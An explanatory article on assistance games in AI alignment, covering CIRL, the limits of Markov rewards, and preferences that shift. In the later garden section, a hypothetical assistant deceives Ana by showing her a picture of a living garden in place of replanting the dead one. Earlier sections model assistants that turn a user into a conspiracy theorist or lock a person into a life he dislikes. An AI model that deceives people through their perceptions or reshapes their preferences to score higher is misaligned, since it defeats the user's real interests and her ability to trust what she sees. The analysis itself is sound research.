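# Reward over world states in assistance games: what the assumption rules out and how such assistants behave

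## What an assistance game is

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI assistant who work toward a goal that only the person knows. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on her goal, so the assistant does better the more it learns about what she wants, and she does better the more she helps it learn. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, use the model to study what goes wrong when people write down a system's goal before it runs, as engineers usually do, and specify it incorrectly, as often happens. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a textbook example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that is rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up repeatedly.

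"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) gave assistance games the form that later versions build on. The reward is a function of the state of the world and the two players' actions, not of what the person sees, feels or believes. This is easy to overlook because in the 2016 version the person sees the whole state anyway. The definition rests on two older ideas, the Markov decision process and inverse reinforcement learning.

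### Decision processes and inferred rewards

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a single agent that acts over time. It has a set of states, which are the conditions the situation can be in, and a set of actions. A transition distribution gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on these, so the state has to include whatever matters about the past. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The agent seeks a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. For example, a coffee pot is either empty or full, and the agent can brew or wait. Brewing fills an empty pot nine times in ten, and every step with a full pot earns a reward of 1.

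Sometimes the agent cannot see the state and receives only observations that depend on it. The model is then a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and revises it as observations come in.

Planning starts from a reward function and ends with behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the other way: it starts from behaviour, assumes that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so, and works out which reward function would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified the central nuisance, which is that a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour. (A reward of zero everywhere fits all of them.)

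In an assistance game, the robot's objective is fixed as "maximise reward for the human", and it learns what that reward is by watching her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object to the alternative of having the robot infer a person's reward function and maximise it as its own, because people's behaviour reveals a desire for coffee and "we don't want the robot to want coffee!" In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell described a robot that watches a person get up, wash and have coffee, then washes its own face and tries to drink coffee itself. The person would rather find the coffee ready when she has finished washing.

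A deeper problem is that inverse reinforcement learning models the person as if nobody were watching her. Someone who makes her own coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where the spare supplies are or what to do about a pot left too long on the hot plate. If she knew that the robot was learning, she would explain, demonstrate and let it try, even though some of its first cups would be bad. To represent this teaching, the model needs two decision makers, the person and the robot.

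### The 2016 definition

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, is a Markov decision process with a second actor who does not know the reward. Hadfield-Menell described it to Filan as the simplest base case of an assistance game. These are its parts:

- S, the set of world states. An element s describes the modelled situation completely.
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and to the assistant. (The 2016 paper calls the assistant the robot, hence the subscript.)
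- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability that the next state is s′, given the present state and both actions.
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, is the human's, and it does not change during the game.
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward function, which returns a real number for a state, a pair of actions and a parameter.
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probability distribution over starting states and parameters, which both players know.
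- γ, the discount factor.

Before play begins, s₀ and θ are drawn from P₀. The human learns θ, while the assistant knows only how likely each value was. In each round, both players see the current state s, and each picks an action. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), and each sees what the other did. The next state is then drawn from T. The assistant's policy may depend on the states and actions so far but not on the rewards, because an assistant that could observe its rewards could often work out θ from them.

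*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the game with a kitchen. The human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), and she cannot tell the assistant which. The state records the ingredients prepared so far, θ is the recipe she wants, and both players earn 1 if the right dish results and 0 otherwise. If she starts with bread, the assistant learns little, because both recipes need bread. If she starts with a tomato, it can infer that she wants soup. She therefore has good reason to start with a tomato if she wants soup, and the assistant has good reason to watch what she chooses, although the reward contains no term for teaching or learning.

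A solution is an optimal policy pair: one policy for each player, chosen so that together they give the highest expected shared reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that such a pair is the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. A real person and machine don't coordinate this way, so the pair's expected reward is an upper limit on what they can achieve.

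Every CIRL game reduces to a POMDP with a single decision maker, which makes an optimal pair of policies easier to compute. The POMDP's hidden state is (s, θ), so there are |S|·|Θ| hidden states, and some optimal policy pair depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about θ. The number of possible actions can be very large, because at every step the decision maker must pick the assistant's action and a complete rule for what the human does under each possible θ. Malik and colleagues count |A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R| such choices. In the kitchen, with two recipes, three ingredients and the option of doing nothing, that makes 4² × 4 = 64, and with ten recipes it would make more than four million. Their method computes the human's best reply directly from the assistant's plan, so it needs to search over only the assistant's four actions.

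### Paperclips and staples

An example from the 2016 paper shows the role of the assistant's belief. The human wants office supplies. She acts once, making two items in any mix of paperclips and staples. Then the assistant acts once, making 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The parameter θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on paperclips, so a batch is worth θ × (paperclips) + (1 − θ) × (staples). At the start, the assistant treats every value of θ as equally likely.

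The assistant has nothing more to learn when its turn comes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it should act as if θ equaled m, the average of its belief. Ninety paperclips are worth 90m, ninety staples are worth 90(1 − m), and the mixed batch is worth 50 for any m. The mixed batch is therefore the best choice only when m lies between 4/9 and 5/9.

Suppose the human follows a simple policy: two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if it is above 2/3. The assistant knows this policy and updates its beliefs about θ when it sees what the human chooses.

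| Human makes | Assistant's belief about θ | Average m | 90 staples | 50 of each | 90 paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | between 0 and 1/3 | 1/6 | **75** | 50 | 15 |
| 1 of each | between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 | 45 | **50** | 45 |
| 2 paperclips | between 2/3 and 1 | 5/6 | 15 | 50 | **75** |

The right-hand columns give the expected value of each batch. The assistant's choice changes with its belief from row to row, while the machinery and the stock of supplies stay the same.

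With the same numbers, a helpful human should not simply do what is best for her at the moment. Let θ be 0.49, a faint preference for staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so an expert who ignores the assistant makes two staples. An assistant that expects such an expert infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, the assistant makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. She gives up 0.02 on her own move, but the total rises by about four. In general, making one of each leads to a total of 51 and making two staples leads to 92(1 − θ), so one of each is better for any θ above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, it stays better up to 51/92, or about 0.554. An expert who ignored the assistant would choose it only at exactly 0.5.

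Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried this in simulation. A demonstrator steered a path across a grid with several rewarding areas, and the robot then had to act from a random starting point. The expert path went straight to the best area and stayed there. The teaching path also visited another rewarding area, which taught the robot more about the rewards across the grid. Across 500 randomly drawn parameters, teaching paths led to smaller losses than expert ones. Because the demonstrator was a program, the result shows what a good teacher would gain but not whether people teach this way.

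The 2016 solutions also assume that the human makes no mistakes. The usual way to relax this assumption is to model her as Boltzmann-rational, which means she chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliable she is. If one option is worth 1 and another is worth 0, she picks the better one half the time when β is 0, about 73% of the time when β is 1, and more than 99% of the time when β is 5. Malik and colleagues showed how to solve CIRL games for such a human. In their version, the value of an action accounts for how the assistant will respond to it, so a human who makes mistakes can still teach the assistant.

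### The hidden-goal forerunner

The idea of an assistant that does not know its user's goal predates CIRL. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, treated the user's goal as the hidden state of a POMDP. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) set out the general model, called a hidden-goal Markov decision process. In their doorman example, a person crosses a grid of rooms to fetch something, and each move requires opening a door. The assistant can open doors ahead of her if it guesses where she is going. The full state consists of the visible situation and the hidden goal.

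In the hidden-goal model, the person's policy is part of the specification. It gives the probability of each of her actions for every state and goal, and it need not be optimal, so the model can represent human error. But because her policy is fixed, she never acts in order to inform the assistant, for example by stepping toward a door to show the doorman where she wants to go. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count the hidden-goal model as a special case of theirs, CIRL, with θ standing for the goal. They name the treatment of the human as the main difference, since in CIRL she is a player with reasons to teach the assistant.

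### When the players see only part of the state

In both models, the human and the assistant see everything except the goal, whereas real people see only a fraction of what goes on around them. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) defined assistance games broadly enough to allow for limited observation but, according to *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2025), did not study its consequences.

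The partially observable assistance game, as Emmons and colleagues define it, keeps every part of CIRL and adds three: a set of observations for the human, a set for the assistant, and a distribution O(o_H, o_A | s′, a_H, a_A), where the subscript A now marks the assistant. After the game moves to the next state s′, each player receives an observation drawn from O, with probabilities that depend on s′ and the actions both players just took. The assistant's action can therefore change what the human observes. Each player then acts on a private history of observations and past actions, and the human also acts on θ.

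This generality makes the game harder to solve. The reduction to |S|·|Θ| hidden states worked because θ was the only thing that one player knew and the other did not. Now each player may know facts about the world that the other doesn't, and finding an optimal policy pair is NEXP-hard in general, so it takes at least exponential time in the worst case. Some work uses a more tractable setup. For example, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies a repeated game in which the human observes a hidden state of the world and the assistant observes only her actions.

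The reward function in the partially observable game is still R(s, a_H, a_A; θ), a function of the state, the two actions and the parameter. The human's observation o_H and the probabilities she assigns to states of the world after observing are not arguments of R, though they affect her actions and can thereby affect the reward she earns. Suppose two runs of the game have the same θ, states and actions, and the coffee pot in the kitchen is full from the third step on. If she sees the full pot in one run, but sees nothing and believes it is empty in the other, both runs earn the same reward.

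## What a reward over states can and cannot express

The two runs of the coffee example earn the same reward because they pass through the same states. This is true only if the state does not include whether the woman sees the full pot, and the definition of an assistance game leaves this open.

### Two readings of "world state"

A world state must contain enough information to determine the probabilities of the next state given the two actions, and the reward given the two actions and θ. This information can include any kind of fact. In the office-supplies example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the state consists of the number of paperclips the human owns, the number of staples, and the current round.

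The state s can be read narrowly, as describing only the human's surroundings, or widely, as describing everything, including her body and brain. The office-supplies state is narrow, but the definition of S doesn't require that.

On the wide reading, s is a pair (w, m), where w is the condition of her surroundings and m is the condition of her body and brain. Suppose she has a bad back, and m includes how much pain she feels, from 0 to 10. Then R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) = −pain(m) is a function of the state, even though it depends only on her experience. The same holds for warmth or the taste of coffee. As long as the experience depends on the condition of her body and brain, and s includes that condition, some function of s tracks the experience. The two coffee runs differ in m, so a reward function can assign them different values.

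The form of the reward therefore does not exclude concerns with pleasure and pain, but the modeller can still exclude them by leaving pain out of S or Θ. If every θ in Θ is a weighting of paperclips against staples, the game rules out a human who minds pain, however detailed the state is. The assistant cannot learn from watching the human that she minds pain, because it starts by giving that possibility zero probability, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

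The wide reading, taken literally, causes trouble in CIRL, where both players see the whole state. A complete m would include the human's preferences, so the assistant could read θ from it and would have nothing left to learn. A complete m would also determine her next action, but the game treats a_H as her free choice. A workable model includes only some facts about her mind, or hides some of them from the assistant, as the partially observable game allows. Modellers differ on which facts to put in the state. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) includes the human's beliefs, emotions and preferences in θ, which it calls her cognitive state, and uses s only for what lies outside her.

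Defining the state more broadly lets the reward depend on experiences. Other limits come from how the game adds up rewards step by step, and from the assumption that θ is fixed and known to the human.

### When the past matters

Suppose the woman wants soup at one meal each day and a sandwich at the other, in either order. A modeller sets up two states, lunch (L) and dinner (D), and lets the assistant serve soup or a sandwich at each. Her own actions make no difference. Whatever numbers the reward function r assigns to the four combinations, this equation holds:

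[r(L, soup) + γ r(D, sandwich)] + [r(L, sandwich) + γ r(D, soup)] = [r(L, soup) + γ r(D, soup)] + [r(L, sandwich) + γ r(D, sandwich)]

The left side adds the rewards of the two kinds of day she likes, and the right side adds the rewards of the two she dislikes. If each day she likes had a higher reward than each day she dislikes, the left side would be larger, but the two sides are equal because they contain the same four terms. Uncertainty about θ does not change this, because the equation holds for every reward function in Θ.

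This is a household version of a counterexample in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), in which an agent must take a different one of two actions in each of two states. A Markov reward depends only on the current step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state). The paper defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each type, it proves that in some environment there is a task that no Markov reward expresses. The two-state example works for all three types, whatever the transition probabilities or discount factor. In another example, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes exactly those four policies best.

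Abel and colleagues estimated how common such tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and using linear programming to check whether any reward would make exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and more lacked one as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are a poor guide to how often people have wishes that no reward can express, but a wish for variety and a wish that two people take turns are both examples.

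The limit would matter less if a designer only needed the reward to make the best behaviour optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any policy that takes one fixed action in each state, there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal. They still require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because a learning algorithm seldom finds the optimal one in a complex environment. An assistant also needs the full ranking because it does not know θ and has to compare how well each option would do under many values of θ, including values for which that option is second best.

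The usual remedy is state augmentation, or adding variables to the state so that the reward can depend on them. Here the modeller replaces "dinner" with two states, "dinner after soup" and "dinner after a sandwich". A reward of 1 for serving the other dish at dinner, and 0 otherwise, then matches the woman's wishes. This is consistent with the result of Abel and colleagues, which assumes a fixed set of states.

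Augmenting the state with one yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states, and adding ten multiplies it by 1,024. A CIRL game with 1,000 states and 10 possible values of θ reduces to a problem with 10,000 hidden states, or 10,240,000 with ten added variables. If the modeller adds the whole history, the number of states grows exponentially with its length. For this reason Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards over full histories are a reasonable target for learning.

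The modeller must also know what to add to the state. Suppose she does not think of lunch, so the state records only that it is dinner. The woman makes her own meals for a month while the assistant watches. She tosses a coin to choose her lunch and always has the other dish at dinner, so the assistant sees soup at about half the dinners. The best explanation available to it is that she likes the two dishes equally, and more data make it surer of this. When it takes over cooking dinner, it serves the wrong dish about half the time.

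Hadfield-Menell (2021) proves a similar result in his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, for a robot that takes orders from a person. If the robot's model of her preferences omits properties of the world that she cares about, it keeps taking suboptimal actions with positive probability indefinitely. He also gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete representation of her preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses for her. He attributes these losses to the omitted properties sharing resources with those in the objective, so that whatever the system uses for the latter is unavailable for the former.

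### Caution and fairness

A person may care about risk as well as the average result. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher expected reward, 5.5, so a standard agent takes it. Economists model a cautious person by applying a concave function, one that flattens out as it rises, to the total reward. If that function is the square root, the safe option is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66.

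A modeller who faces a single gamble can simply write the square roots into the reward. This stops working when gains accumulate. Take two steps, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and a discount factor of 0.9:

| Rewards at the two steps | Discounted total | Square root of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0.9 | 0.949 |
| 1, 1 | 1.9 | 1.378 |

If a second reward function had the square roots as its discounted totals, the first and last rows would have to add up to the same number as the middle two, for the same reason as with the meals. The first and last add up to 1.378 and the middle two to 1.949, so no such function exists. The second gain is worth less to her if she already has the first, and the state does not record whether she has.

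Skalse and Abate prove a general version for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, then one reward's total is the other's multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. That rules out the square root and every other curved function. "Conceivable" includes trajectories that cannot occur in a particular environment, and they note an exception when the modeller counts only possible ones. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, a second reward can transform the total in any way. This works for the same reason as augmentation, since each state implies its whole past. Skalse and Abate set the exception aside because the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and the resulting reward would produce different behaviour in other environments.

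They also prove that a single Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. Suppose a mother gives out one treat a day and ranks policies by the smaller of her two children's expected totals. Always giving the treat to Ann and always giving it to Ben are equally bad, because one child gets nothing. A daily coin toss is better than either. A single reward that ranks the first two policies equally must assign the same value to a treat for Ann as to a treat for Ben. The coin toss then has the same expected reward as the other two policies, so the reward does not capture her preference.

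### What could have happened

A person who never cancels a subscription may still mind being unable to. Skalse and Abate call a task modal when it depends on what is possible as well as what happens. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to where it started. Ordinary rewards are poorly suited to expressing such instructions.

A robot starts in the hall and can stay there or go down to the cellar. In the cellar it can stay or try the door. The Smiths' cellar door opens from both sides, and the Joneses' locks behind anyone who goes in. Both owners want the robot to guard the wine, as long as it could come back up. Each step in the cellar earns a reward of 1 if the robot could return and −1 if it could not, and each step in the hall earns 0. The Smiths therefore rank "go down and stay there" above "stay in the hall", and the Joneses rank them in the opposite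 order.

Each of these policies produces the same sequence of states and actions in both houses, because a robot that stays in the cellar never tries the door. An ordinary reward R(s, a) therefore gives each policy the same total in both houses. It ranks the two policies the same way in both, and that ranking is wrong in one of them.

Skalse and Abate prove that in any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies exactly as a modal reward does. No ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on the transition probabilities does not affect the ranking. An assistance game specifies the transition distribution T, so an ordinary reward can express the Smiths' wish within a game about their house, as long as Θ contains the right function. A problem arises when the robot applies what it learned from the Smiths in the Joneses' house. It learned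 that the Smiths want it in the cellar, but they wanted it there only if it could get out.

Adding a variable for how the door works would solve this case. But in general the modeller would have to list every state from which return is possible, and Skalse and Abate object that this defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to specify tasks for environments nobody has mapped. They also argue that modal instructions are useful when a robot trains in an imperfect simulation, because a rule against entering states from which it could quickly get into danger is likely to work better in the real world than a rule against the danger itself.

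### A reward parameter that changes

CIRL treats θ as fixed, which is a simplification because people's preferences shift over time and an assistant can shift them. To study this, Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Its transition function, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the joint probability of the next state and the next θ, so an action can alter the human's reward function.

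In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural condition, he wants the system never to show them, even if he comes to believe them. If the system does show them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants it to always show them, even if he later stops believing them. No policy is best by the standards of both versions of Bob. They call such a case normatively ambiguous, since the model does not determine which policy is optimal.

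Adding up each step's reward as Bob judges it at the time may seem like a fair compromise. Showing him a conspiracy theory costs 100 at the first step, when he still objects, and earns 100 at every later step. Over any interaction longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert him and keep going. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective with seven others:

| Objective | Which θ judges each step | Main weakness |
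|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The θ he has at that step | Can favour changing him into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The θ he ends up with | Favours converting Bob even in a one-step interaction |
| Initial reward | The θ he starts with | Can lock in early preferences that he would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | The θs he would have had without the system | Gives up on helping him improve on that course |
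| Constrained real-time reward | The θ he has at that step, but the system may not alter how θ evolves | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The θ he has at that step, looking one step ahead | Can favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One θ chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable θ, each of which must rate the policy at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

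An assistant that maximises a person's initial reward may still have a reason to change that person, even though later changes in the person do not affect the score. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that maximises his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, while he rates every step at −10.

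Adding θ to the state does not settle what should count as optimal, as Carroll and colleagues argue. Once the state is (s, θ), the modeller must still choose a single reward for showing a conspiracy theory to a Bob who already believes in them. If she uses his current rating, she has chosen real-time reward. If she uses the rating of the Bob who started the interaction, she has chosen initial reward and must also record his first θ in the state. The larger state can express either choice, but it gives her no reason to prefer one.

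An ordinary assistance game cannot represent the change in Bob's tastes because its θ is fixed. If Θ contains both of his tastes, an assistant that watches him seek out conspiracy theories after his conversion will take this as evidence that he wanted them from the start. Since no action can alter θ in the model, the assistant has no reason to convert him to get a higher score later, but it also has no reason to avoid converting him by accident.

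The examples are tiny, with numbers that Carroll and colleagues chose to prove that each objective can fail. They make no claim about how often real systems do. They assume that the modeller knows every reachable θ and how each arises, so the difficulty does not come from a lack of data. They also observe that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable. Bob's numbers would equally fit a patient who hates his physiotherapy exercises at first and is glad of them afterwards, so the numbers alone do not determine whether the change is corruption or recovery.

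### A human who does not know her own reward

CIRL also assumes that the human knows θ from the start. But someone who has just moved into a new office has to try different desk arrangements to find out which one she likes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this situation with a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, that each pay a random reward with an unknown average. In each round the human suggests an arm, the robot decides which arm to pull, and the human sees the reward. The robot sees only the human's suggestions and its own choices. θ now describes the arms' payoffs and is still fixed, but neither player knows it at the start.

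In this setting, a robot can easily help someone who knows what she wants, even if she makes mistakes. It pulls the arm she has suggested most often. If she suggests the best arm more often than any other, the expected total loss compared with always pulling the best arm stays bounded however long the game lasts. In a standard bandit problem, where the player has to learn each arm's average reward, this loss grows at least logarithmically with time.

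The same robot can fail someone who is still learning. Suppose her old desk arrangement satisfies her half the time and a new one would satisfy her 70% of the time. She tries the new one first, has a bad day, and from then on asks for whichever has the better record, which is the old one. A robot that follows her most frequent request, and her latest request if there is a tie, returns to the old arrangement and stays with it, so she never gets a chance to improve her opinion of the new one. Chan and colleagues prove that a greedy learner and a robot of this kind can get stuck in this way. The robot treats her repeated requests as independent evidence, even though they all result from one bad day.

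A better robot sometimes overrides her so that she can learn. Chan and colleagues show that if she suggests the arm with the best record to date more often than any other arm, a robot can bring the pair's average loss per round toward zero over time. The robot keeps trying every arm, but less and less often, and otherwise pulls the arm she has suggested most.

A human who learns badly on her own can still help the robot play well. Suppose rewards are either 0 or 1, and she suggests the same arm again after a 1 and a different arm after a 0. Alone, she would never stop returning to bad arms. But the robot can infer the last reward exactly from her suggestion, so it can do as well as the best possible player who sees the rewards directly. The robot has to know her rule to do this. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell notes that such communicative strategies can perform arbitrarily badly if the robot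 decodes her choices differently from the way she encodes them.

Someone who cannot put what she wants into words may still know what she wants. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, consider someone like an architect, who can recognize a good design but cannot write down a reward function for it. Her θ is fixed and she acts on it, so a reward over states can represent her preferences. Their assistant gives advice while she makes the decisions, and it infers both her reward function and her biases from how she responds. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing an inventory, it did better than an assistant that ignored users' biases.

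An assistant that corrects biases must distinguish them from preferences, and the limits on Markov rewards affect what it counts as a bias. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extends the assistive bandit to risk-averse humans and treats their caution as a bias that the robot should eliminate. This helps someone who misjudges the odds. Another person may be cautious because she cares more about avoiding a bad total than about winning a good one. Unless the state includes a running total, no θ describes her, so the assistant can only treat her caution as an error, and it will take gambles for her that she was trying to avoid.

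## When the human cares about her own perceptions or beliefs

An assistant can be wrong about what a person's reward depends on, which is a more basic mistake than treating caution as a bias. Someone who wants her garden to be alive, whether or not she looks at it, has a state-based reward, like the human in an ordinary assistance game. Someone who wants to see a green garden from her window has a perception-based reward, which depends only on what she observes. Someone who wants to feel sure that her garden is alive has a belief-based reward, which depends on the probabilities she assigns to states of the world.

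It usually makes no difference which of these people an assistant works for, because living gardens look green and people who see a green garden conclude that it is alive. It matters when the assistant can change what the person sees without changing the garden.

### A garden and a picture of a garden

Ana's garden has died. Her assistant can replant it, which subtracts 3 from the reward they share; put a lifelike picture of a living garden in her window, which subtracts 1; or do nothing. A state-based Ana gets a reward of 10 if the garden lives, and a perception-based Ana gets 10 if the view from her window shows a living garden.

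| Assistant's choice | Garden | View | State-based Ana | Perception-based Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replant | alive | green | **7** | 7 |
| Hang the picture | dead | green | −1 | **9** |
| Do nothing | dead | bare | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary assistance game can model both versions of Ana. The modeller adds the view to the state, so that a state is a pair such as (dead garden, green view), and includes both reward functions in Θ.

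Suppose the modeller forgets the perception-based reward and includes only state-based rewards in Θ. The assistant then always replants. A perception-based Ana still gets her green view, but her reward is 7, when she could have had the same view and a reward of 9.

Now let Θ contain both types, and let p be the probability that the assistant gives to the perception-based one. Replanting is worth 7 to both types. Hanging the picture has an expected value of 9p − (1 − p), or 10p − 1, which is more than 7 only when p is above 0.8. An assistant that is 75% confident that Ana cares only about the view should therefore still replant. The threshold is high because replanting for a perception-based Ana loses only 2, while hanging a picture for a state-based Ana loses 8.

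The assistant could also ask Ana, who has no reason to lie because they share the reward. A clear answer lets it earn 9 with probability p and 7 otherwise, or 7 + 2p on average. Without asking, its best choice is to replant if p is below 0.8 and to hang the picture if p is above 0.8. Asking adds 2p in the first case and 8 − 8p in the second. The gain is largest at p = 0.8, where it is 1.6. At p = 0.05 it is only 0.1, which may be less than the nuisance of being asked. Watching her would not work as well as asking, because the two types behave alike as long as the view is accurate.

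An assistant rewarded only for the view, perhaps through a camera that scores how green the window looks, hangs the picture whatever Ana cares about. A state-based Ana then gets −1 instead of 7. With these numbers, a modeller who could include only one type in Θ should choose the state-based one unless she is more than 80% sure that Ana cares only about the view. If replanting cost 9.5, however, it would bring a state-based Ana only 0.5, and the assistant should hang the picture whenever p is above 0.15.

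### When the reward is her confidence

Next, suppose Ana's reward is 10 times the probability she assigns to the garden being alive, minus the cost of the assistant's action. There is a 0.5 probability that a frost has killed the garden. The assistant can see whether it did, but Ana has only the view from her window, and she can't tell a picture of the garden from the garden itself. If the garden has survived, the assistant leaves it alone. If it has died, the assistant has the same three options as before.

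What Ana concludes from a green view depends on what she expects the assistant to do with a dead garden. If she knows that it replants the garden or does nothing, a green view means that the garden is alive, so her probability that it is alive rises to 1. If she knows that it hangs pictures, the view would be green either way, so she learns nothing from it and her probability stays at 0.5. A bare view always means that the garden is dead.

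The table gives the reward when the garden has in fact died:

| Ana expects the assistant to | It replants | It hangs the picture | It does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| replant | 7 | **9** | 0 |
| hang the picture | 2 | **4** | 0 |
| do nothing | 7 | **9** | 0 |

If Ana knows the assistant's policy, only the diagonal counts, where she expects what the assistant actually does. Replanting is best there, giving 7, against 4 for hanging pictures and 0 for doing nothing. But once she expects replanting, the assistant can get 9 for her by hanging a picture instead. In every row the picture beats replanting by 2, because her view and her belief are the same either way and the picture is cheaper. Hanging the picture is the only policy that remains best when Ana expects it.

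If Ana understands that her assistant maximises her reward, she can work this out. She then stops trusting the green view, but hanging the picture is still the assistant's best response. She is also worse off when the garden survives, because she is only half sure that it is there. Averaged over good and bad winters, her reward is 8.5 if she knows the assistant replants, 4.5 if she knows it hangs pictures, and 5 if it never does anything. She would be better off if the assistant had no pictures, because it would then replant and she would know that it did.

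This cannot happen in an ordinary assistance game, where the optimal policy pair is always an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Because the players share a reward, if the assistant could raise its reward by switching, the original pair would not have been optimal. With a belief-based reward, the payoff U(π, b) depends on both the policies π and Ana's beliefs b. If Ana knows the policy, the best one maximises U(π, b(π)), where b(π) stands for the beliefs of someone who knows π. In an equilibrium, π must be the best choice while b stays fixed. Replanting maximises U(π, b(π)) but is not an equilibrium, because switching to the picture gives a payoff of 9, though only while Ana does not know about the switch.

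The two players have no conflict of interest, but the assistant has no way to commit to replanting and Ana has no way to check that it does.

### Psychological games

*Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1989) pioneered a game-theoretic framework for payoffs of this kind. In a traditional game, a player's utility depends only on the moves everyone made. In a psychological game, it also depends on her beliefs about what others would do, her beliefs about their beliefs, and so on. In a taxi example from *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009), Abi feels guilty if she tips less than she thinks the driver expects. If she has w pounds, tips m, and thinks he expects μ, her utility is w − m − 2 max(μ − m, 0). Each pound she holds back below μ adds one to her utility, but the guilt subtracts two, so she tips exactly μ. If she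 starts with 20 pounds and tips 4, her utility is 16 when she thinks he expects 4, and 14 when she thinks he expects 5.

Beliefs already matter in the assistance game because the assistant is unsure of θ, but Battigalli and Dufwenberg explain how beliefs about a fixed parameter differ from beliefs about what other players will do. Beliefs about a fixed parameter are as external to the game as the parameter itself. The modeller specifies them at the start, which settles the payoff for a given course of play. Beliefs about what other players will do come out of the analysis of the game, so if payoffs depend on them, the payoff for the same course of play is settled only when the analysis has determined how people play.

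In the 1989 framework, the only beliefs that could affect a player's utility were her own beliefs before play started. Ana's garden falls outside both limits. Ana cares about what she believes after looking out of the window, and the assistant shares her reward, so its payoff depends on her beliefs. Battigalli and Dufwenberg extended the framework to cover both cases. In one of their examples, a doctor, Hal, must choose a treatment for Gwen, who is anxious about her health, and the most appropriate treatment would reveal to her how ill she is.

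The garden table illustrates the solution concept, psychological Nash equilibrium, which *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) restates to check such games by computer. A psychological Nash equilibrium pairs a profile of strategies with a profile of beliefs. The beliefs must match the strategies, and no player can gain by switching strategy while the beliefs stay fixed.

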